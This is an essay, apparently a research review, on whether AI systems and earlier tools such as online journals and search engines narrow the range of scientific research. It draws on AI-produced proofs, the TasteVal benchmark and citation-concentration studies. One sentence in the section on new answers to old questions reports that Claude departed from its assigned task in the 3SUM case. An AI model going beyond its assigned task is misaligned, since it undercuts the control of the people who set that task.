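### A construction that an expert did not recognise

Suppose each pair of neighbouring countries on a map has a rule by which the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a suitable colouring is easy to find, because choosing one country's colour settles the rest. In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes extremely hard if nearly all, but not all, of the rules can hold at once. With enough colours, there may be no fast method that can always satisfy even 1% of the rules on maps where 99% can hold. This claim, known as the Unique Games Conjecture,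 implies that for many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is just as hard.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean could verify. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes text messages about it from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with so much repetition that a few spot checks reveal errors. The new code differed from both of the standard codes that Moshkovitz compared it with.

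These were first impressions from the night of the release, and Moshkovitz still suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist. Even so, this case is the clearest evidence here against the claim that models return only conventional ideas, because someone who knew the usual tools well did not recognise the proof's main tool.

### The cheapest network

A company that wants to connect a group of towns with the least cable needs a minimum spanning tree. Researchers already had a method that uses random choices to find one in time proportional to the size of the network. The best method without random choices took slightly longer, by a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could exist. Closing this gap was a famous open problem for decades, and Moshkovitz spent about two years on it.

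In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved a problem that specialists had long failed to solve. Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. The case shows that a model can supply the ideas for such a result, though they do not say in their statement how unusual those ideas were.

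### Two companies, similar proofs

Different AI systems may produce ideas that are new to people but similar to each other. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. After an early look, Aaronson thought the two proofs used similar techniques. Both compress the calculation in a sophisticated way and then apply diagonalisation, a method dating from the nineteenth century.

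One pair of proofs is weak evidence, since the problem may have only one workable solution at present, and mathematicians also sometimes find the same proof independently. But the pair fits the second claim in the chain, that models give similar suggestions to different people. The similarity did no harm here because one correct proof is enough. It would matter more if both models had worked on the same unsuccessful approach, and outsiders would probably never hear about that.

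Companies mostly announce successes, so the published cases can't show how often models fail, or whether they fail in the same way. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems earlier in the year, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other problems without success, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

### New answers to old questions

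In all four cases, people had posed the question years earlier. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) describes another such case, a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 and an AI proved in November 2026. The 3SUM case is a partial exception because Claude departed from its assigned task, but the assumptions it refuted were already famous.

The questions were also precise enough for a computer to check the answers, which probably makes a large difference to how far a model can depart from convention. If a program can check proofs, researchers can have a model try a thousand strange approaches and keep the one that works, so the model's bias towards typical ideas only slows the search. An ecologist deciding which question deserves the next five years of fieldwork has no such program. The ecologist may follow the model's first plausible suggestion,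 and another ecologist may receive the same one.

The cases therefore refute the claim that language models can offer only conventional ideas, but they are much weaker evidence about how models affect the range of questions scientists ask. They show that AI discoveries can give people new questions. Alman and Vassilevska Williams end with a list of such questions, including which assumptions should replace the two that were disproved, and whether a computer can find three points on a line faster than the textbook method.

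### Choosing experiments when the problem is fixed

Models can also choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Their test measures the last two abilities with eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. In each task, a model proposed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours.

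Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each task, so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

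This efficiency did not come from inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either; 72% combined published components, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% substantially changed a component. With a clear target and 40 hours of computing, choosing well among known options may be the best strategy.

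The models' performance also seems to depend on having a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried this harder version, so they might have struggled as well.

TasteVal also scores each attempt separately, so its scores don't measure how similar the attempts are. If fifty laboratories let Opus 5.5 plan their experiments, each might progress faster while all of them ran very similar experiments. Each model attempted each task six times, so the existing records could be used to measure how much its choices vary between attempts.

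### When a model finds the question

Some AI systems now generate research questions as well as answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that algorithms have sometimes formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help. This goes further than the proofs and algorithms described above, because a researcher would otherwise have had to think of the conjecture. But a computer can check whether a conjecture is true much more easily than whether it is worth proving.

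In Schwartz's project, which was outside mathematics, Claude found problems in other fields that suited it, but Schwartz needed specialists to steer the work towards questions that mattered. This suggests that models find valid questions more easily than important ones, though one project with one model can't establish that.

### Do the successes draw researchers towards checkable problems?

If AI makes precise problems much easier to solve, researchers may spend more time on them and less on vaguer ones, much as natural scientists are drawn to data-rich topics. AI's early successes in mathematics were concentrated. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that the greatest had come on questions posed by Paul Erdős, who left thousands, and that mathematicians were studying what made these questions unusual.

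There are some signs that AI pulls researchers towards questions with checkable answers. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed to a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint attempt to prove P≠NP, the conjecture that computers can't quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Successes also attract follow-up work. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared in the same month as the original proof. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), also written with AI help, cited the spanning tree paper two days after it appeared, in work on a neighbouring problem. But breakthroughs attracted follow-up work long before AI, so these papers don't show that anyone abandoned a less checkable question.

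The range of problems that suit AI is also growing, which should weaken any pull towards a narrow set of them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Yuen (2026) describes mixed feelings about a set of AI results, including one on a problem Yuen had worked on for years as a student. Earlier announcements had affected Yuen less, but these results answered questions whose importance Yuen felt deeply. At least some of the problems AI solves are therefore ones specialists already cared about, rather than ones they took up because a model could handle them.

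Fear of losing a race to AI could push researchers away from famous problems. On September 11, 2026, Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Minzer had worked on related problems for seven years. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that within three days he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page proof of a weaker result, which they had still been writing up. Huxiu warns that the constant risk of being overtaken could leave young researchers with fewer topics to choose from.

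That pressure might widen research or narrow it. In Kitcher's model, chemists leave a crowded method because they are unlikely to win the prize. Mathematicians who expect an AI to solve any well-known problem first might likewise turn to questions nobody has posed yet. In messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz imagined such a future, in which mathematics becomes "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas that AI can help carry out. But a doctoral student who needs a publication within two years may find it safer to let a model prove something small and precise.

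Much may depend on what universities reward. Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, urges senior computer scientists to decide what their field is for, whether that is creating knowledge, spreading it, teaching students or solving society's problems. If departments keep hiring people mainly for solving conjectures, young researchers will have good reason to choose problems that AI can solve. But if departments give more credit for posing good questions and explaining AI's proofs, the same tools could leave people more time for both. So far the evidence consists of a few people's reactions over a few months. A better test would be to compare papers from before and after 2026 to see whether a growing share answer questions from existing lists of open problems.

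## Earlier worries: online journals, search engines and citation habits

Long before chatbots could suggest hypotheses, researchers worried that the range of research would narrow. Some feared that online journals would lead scientists to cite the same few papers, or that search engines would show only the most popular pages. Others thought that scientists would keep relying on famous work as their fields grew. These disputes began years or decades ago, so researchers have had time to check many of the predictions.

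### Online journals

Scientists looking for an article in a printed journal had to leaf through titles and abstracts, and might come across something unrelated but interesting. Online, they type a few words and follow links between articles. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, argued that this faster method narrows science. Evans combined 34 million articles and their citations from 1945 to 2005 with records of which journals were online between 1998 and 2005, according to a summary by EASE, an association of science editors. As more issues came online, scientists cited newer articles, and their citations went to fewer articles and journals. The average age of cited articles fell by about a month for each extra year of issues online, according to Open Access News (2008).

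Evans blamed the way people search. In Research Information's *Online journals reduce citation count*, Evans explains that poor indexing forced print readers to look through many articles to learn what they covered, while people searching online can quickly discard whatever seems irrelevant or dated and learn sooner which papers their colleagues think important. *Impact of Online Journals on Citation Rates* (2008) reproduces a passage from the original article, which suggests that browsing in print drew researchers through unrelated work and so encouraged broader comparisons.

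The citation data did not show whether this was a loss. Harnad (2008) replied in *The Paradox of Online Access* that scientists with more papers to choose from may have become better at picking the most useful ones. Open Access News suggested that researchers might be reading more but citing less, and pointed to another study in which better access led people to request many more articles. An immunologist, for example, could get ideas from thirty papers and cite only the ten that everyone knows. Reference lists would then become more alike even though researchers were drawing ideas from more varied sources.

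Evans later co-wrote the study by Hao and colleagues, which found that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. In Gizmodo's *AI Could Be Making Scientists Less Creative*, Evans compares that result with what happened when journals went online, so it matters how well the earlier finding has held up.

### Did scientists turn to newer work?

Citations shifted towards older articles, contrary to the prediction about newer work. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Verstak, Acharya and colleagues, 2014) examined citations in English-language journals and conference papers from 1990 to 2013. In 2013, 36% of citations went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. The share rose in 231 of 261 subject categories. It grew about twice as much between 2002 and 2013, when publishers put most of their archives online, as between 1990 and 2001. This happened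 even though nearly three times as many articles came out in 2013 as in 1990, which should have drawn citations towards recent work.

Verstak and colleagues all worked at Google, and one of the tools they credited with the change was Google Scholar, the company's search engine for academic papers. But an independent team, Martín-Martín, Orduna-Malea and colleagues (2016), found the same trend in other data. In *Back to the past*, they reported that the typical age of cited articles was higher in 2013 than in 2003 in most fields for which they had exact figures.

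Martín-Martín and colleagues were less sure that the trend toward citing older papers was good news. Traditional databases listed the newest papers first, whereas Google Scholar's ranking depends heavily on citations, which older papers have had more time to collect. They suspected that scientists were citing old papers partly because these appeared on the first page of results. But they also describe work by Davis and Cochran, who argued that technology can't be the whole explanation because the shift toward older papers began decades before Google existed.

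If Google Scholar did contribute, then moving from paper to screen affects what scientists read in ways that depend on how the software orders its results. A list of older references isn't necessarily more varied, since many scientists may be citing the same classics.

### Why measures of concentration disagree

The larger dispute is over whether citations have become more concentrated on a few papers. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, answered Evans with data on 27 million papers. In 1990, the most cited 24% of medical papers received 80% of the citations that medical papers received within two years. By 2005, it took 33% of papers to reach 80%. The share rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. In medicine and the natural sciences, citations had become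 more concentrated between the 1960s and about 1990, then spread out as journals went online, the opposite of what one would expect from Evans's argument.

Larivière and colleagues also used Evans's own measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each paper's share of citations. It fell too, but this is weaker evidence because the index also depends on the number of papers. If N papers have equal shares, the index is 1/N, so doubling the number of papers halves it even if citations are no more evenly shared.

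They called their evidence of falling concentration "practically irrefutable", but acknowledged that they had not used data on which journals were online. Their results describe the overall trend, while Evans tried to isolate the effect of one change. Evans could be right that online access concentrated citations somewhat, but wrong about the overall trend, if longer reference lists and a growing number of scientists spread citations out by more.

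Whether citation inequality appears to rise or fall also depends on whether researchers count papers that nobody cites. Suppose a field has ten papers, five with four citations each and five with none, and four of the uncited papers later receive one citation each. Across all ten papers, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.35, which means citations have become more equal. Among cited papers alone, it rises from 0 to 0.28, because there were five equally cited papers and there are now nine with unequal counts.

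Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, showed that this happens with real data. They followed each year's papers forward to see who cited them, and also worked backwards from each year's reference lists, both with and without uncited papers. They prefer the forward method with uncited papers included, because leaving those out ignores part of the scientific record.

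Other researchers have counted journals or people instead of papers. *Rise of the Rest* (Acharya, Verstak and colleagues, 2014), another study from Google, treated the ten most cited journals in each of 261 categories as the elite and measured how many citations went to other journals. *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (Nielsen and Andersen, 2021) studied the most cited 1% of scientists in a set of about four million. The table gives Aarhus University's figures for the 2021 result.

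| What researchers counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All papers, including uncited ones (Kozlowski and colleagues) | 1980–2020 | Inequality fell by 5–8% |
| Cited papers only, followed forward (Kozlowski and colleagues) | 1980–2020 | Inequality was steady or fell by up to 2.5% |
| Cited papers only, from reference lists (Kozlowski and colleagues) | 1980–2020 | Inequality rose by 4–7% |
| Journals outside each category's top ten (Acharya and colleagues) | 1995–2013 | Share of citations rose from 27% to 47% |
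| Most cited 1% of scientists (Nielsen and Andersen) | 2000–2015 | Share of citations rose from 14% to 21% |

The result for journals is weaker than it looks. If a field grows from 50 journals to 100 and the elite is still ten journals, the elite's share will probably fall even if scientists are as attached to famous journals as ever. But *Are elite journals declining?* (2013) tracked individual journals and found that well-known ones had published a falling share of the most cited papers since about 1990.

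Citations can also spread out across papers while becoming concentrated among fewer scientists. Suppose ten scientists write one paper each and every paper gets ten citations, so each scientist has a tenth of the total. If one of them runs a large laboratory and also becomes a co-author of four of the others' papers, that scientist is credited with 50 of the group's 140 citations, or 36%, although every paper still has ten. Kozlowski and colleagues give co-authorship as one reason for the difference between papers and authors. Andersen worked on both studies, so they don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

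Concentration among people could still narrow research. Andersen told Aarhus University that a small elite might gain great influence over "what is even considered as research topics", though the data do not show why its share grew. Concentration can also occur between countries. *Leading countries in global science increasingly receive more citations than other countries* (Gomez, Herman and Parigi, 2022) compared citations between countries with the similarity of their abstracts, using nearly 20 million papers. Leading countries increasingly received more citations than others whose research was similar.

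Evans's critics have the stronger case on whether citations were becoming concentrated on fewer papers up to about 2005. The trend after that is less clear. Kozlowski and colleagues found that concentration stopped falling somewhere between 2005 and 2010, then levelled off or rose, depending on the method.

None of these measures shows whether scientists were studying a narrower range of questions. Citations record who gets attention, and that attention could be spread evenly across a thousand papers on the same problem. Researchers who want to measure the effect of language models therefore have to decide beforehand what to compare, or both sides will be able to find a figure that supports their view.

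### Search engines and popular pages

In the early 2000s, many computer scientists feared that search engines would make popular web pages permanently dominant and keep new pages from being noticed. A page that many others link to appears near the top of the results, so more people find it and link to it, which keeps it near the top. Critics called this dominance "googlearchy".

Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, first worked out how strong this cycle should be. If people only followed links at random, a page's visits would be proportional to k, the number of links pointing to it. For search engines, they combined two patterns from real data. A page's rank, r, counted from the top, was roughly proportional to k^−1.1, and the chance that someone clicked on it was roughly proportional to r^−1.63. Putting these together gives

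visits ∝ k^(1.1 × 1.63) ≈ k^1.8.

A page with ten times as many links as another would then get about 60 times as many visits, compared with ten times as many if people only followed links.

In a sample of 28,164 websites, visits rose less than proportionally with links, so popular sites had a smaller advantage than either calculation predicted. Fortunato and colleagues explained this by the variety of people's searches. The search calculation had treated every search as if it returned the whole web in order of popularity, but a real search returns only pages that match the words. A page about repairing one model of accordion can come first if no popular page matches the search.

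The effect can be large. If each search matches a random 0.1% of web pages, the thousand most popular pages have about the same chance of a click, because more popular pages that would outrank a given page are usually missing from the results. When Fortunato and colleagues simulated searches with a realistic range of result sizes, the simulated traffic closely matched the traffic they had observed.

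This is good evidence that the cycle was weaker than people feared, but it doesn't show that search engines were the cause. The traffic figures combined visits from searches with all other visits, and came only from people who had installed a particular browser toolbar. The simulation also assumed that popular pages were no more likely than others to match a search. And the protection against the cycle depends on people searching for different things, since forty crop scientists who type the same words will all see the same page first.

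### The Matthew effect and crowded fields

Scientists favoured famous work before they had any of these tools. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named this tendency the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Recognition depends on the standing of the scientist, university or journal as well as on the work itself. Highly cited papers attract more citations because people see that others have cited them.

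Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that the problem gets worse as fields grow. They suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to judge fall back on those they already know, and authors have to relate their own work to famous papers to be understood. New ideas also arrive so fast that they compete with one another before any can build a following.

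To test this, Chu and Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects. They compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. When a subject published 1,000 papers a year, the predicted correlation between the two rankings was 0.25. At 100,000 papers a year, it was 0.74, so the same papers stayed at the top in nearly the same order. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

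Chu and Evans could not establish that field size was the cause. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider whether young fields try many approaches until they find a productive one, then grow because of it. They found an effect of size beyond that of time, but acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

An unchanging list of most cited papers is also a poor sign of stagnation. The most cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982. It describes a way to measure protein, and Chu and Evans themselves say that it would be hard to call the field stagnant in those years. A laboratory can cite the same method in every paper while using it to answer new questions.

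Chu and Evans measured disruptiveness. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it was based on. In fields with 1,000 papers a year, 49% of papers were more disruptive than not, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000. In 2023, Park and colleagues reported in Nature that papers had been getting less disruptive since 1945. Critics replied that missing data may explain much of the decline. If a database has no references for an old paper, no later paper can be recorded as citing the work it was based on, so the old paper gets the highest possible score. Measured disruptiveness would therefore have fallen as databases became more complete, even if science had not changed. The dispute is not settled, but Park's data ended in 2010, so any real decline began without language models. A fall in disruptiveness after 2022 would need to be compared with that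 earlier trend before it could be attributed to them.

### What carries over to language models

With online journals and search engines, scientists decided for themselves what to look for. Most of those using language models still do, since fewer than 2% of requests to ChatGPT in OpenAI's study asked for a research question. In this respect, the earlier experience is a fair guide to most current use, but not to the rarer cases when a scientist asks what to study next. Scientists could not ask a journal archive that question, so the old data contain no evidence about what happens when many people ask a language model.

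The larger difference is that a language model rewrites documents, whereas a search engine ranks them. Two economists who search for research on rising rents may open the same articles, but each article argues for its own explanation, so the economists can still disagree about which is right. A chatbot may give them both a smooth summary that puts the same cause first. The reassuring results about citations are therefore weak evidence about framing, because they show only that people kept finding a wide range of documents, each of which still presented its author's view of the problem.

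The lesson from Fortunato and colleagues about varied requests applies better to language models. In *IdeaTaste*, agents produced much more varied proposals when each had its own topic. Scientists can also tell a chatbot far more about their work than they can fit into a search box, which should make their requests more varied than searches. But an unusual search can return a page that nobody else sees, whereas a language model has tendencies that affect its response to every request. Chen and colleagues gave models thousands of different sets of papers, and the models still tended to propose connecting separate lines of research. Varied requests may therefore protect the range of subjects better than the range of approaches.

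Scientists also depended on a few suppliers before they used chatbots. By 2016, Google Scholar was already the most used source for finding scientific papers, according to Martín-Martín and colleagues, so scientists relied heavily on one company's ranking. The market for language models may even be less concentrated, but how much the alternatives differ matters more. A scientist dissatisfied with Google Scholar could use a database that listed the newest papers first and would see quite different results, while someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may get a similar answer.

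Both kinds of tool can also learn from data that they have influenced. If scientists cite the papers that Google Scholar puts first, those papers gain citations and stay first. This changes only the order of the results, and people still write the papers. When scientists publish text or ideas from a language model, they also change the content that later models learn from. The history of search engines is a reason to be cautious about predicting the result, because the vicious cycle seemed convincing in theory but was much weaker in the data. However, varied searches weakened that cycle by bringing up pages that already existed. If every chemist follows the same advice from a language model, some papers may never be written, and no search could find them.

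Hiding authors' names and citation counts should weaken the Matthew effect in people, because they respond to visible signs of status, but it may not work for language models. The models that Alemohammad and colleagues tested favoured the same papers even without these signs. About 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences came from the content of the papers, which a journal can't hide from its reviewers.

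Search engine users could see what they were missing by turning to the second page of results or, in Google Scholar, sorting by date, but few did. Going by the pattern that Fortunato and colleagues found in search records, the second page got about a third as many clicks as the first, and the tenth page about 2%. A chatbot's answer has no second page, so its reader may not realise that anything is missing. But the reader can ask which explanations the chatbot left out and get an answer in seconds, which is easier than reading ten pages of results. Designers could have the software list the alternatives unprompted, since the history of Google Scholar suggests that most people accept whatever order they are given.

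Language models may also affect the spread of attention by changing who publishes and how much. Kozlowski and colleagues traced the long fall in uncited papers largely to the growth of research in Europe and Asia, whose scientists cited many papers that North Americans overlooked. If language models help more people publish in English, as Kusumegi and colleagues' results suggest, the models could prolong that fall, whatever advice they give.

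They would also add to the growth in papers that worries Chu and Evans, though that effect is probably small by itself. If field size really is the cause, and the correlation between yearly rankings rises steadily with each tenfold increase in papers, a 50% increase in output would raise the correlation by only about 0.04. Such growth would take many years to fix a field's attention on the same famous papers, and by then scientists may rely on language models to read most new papers for them.
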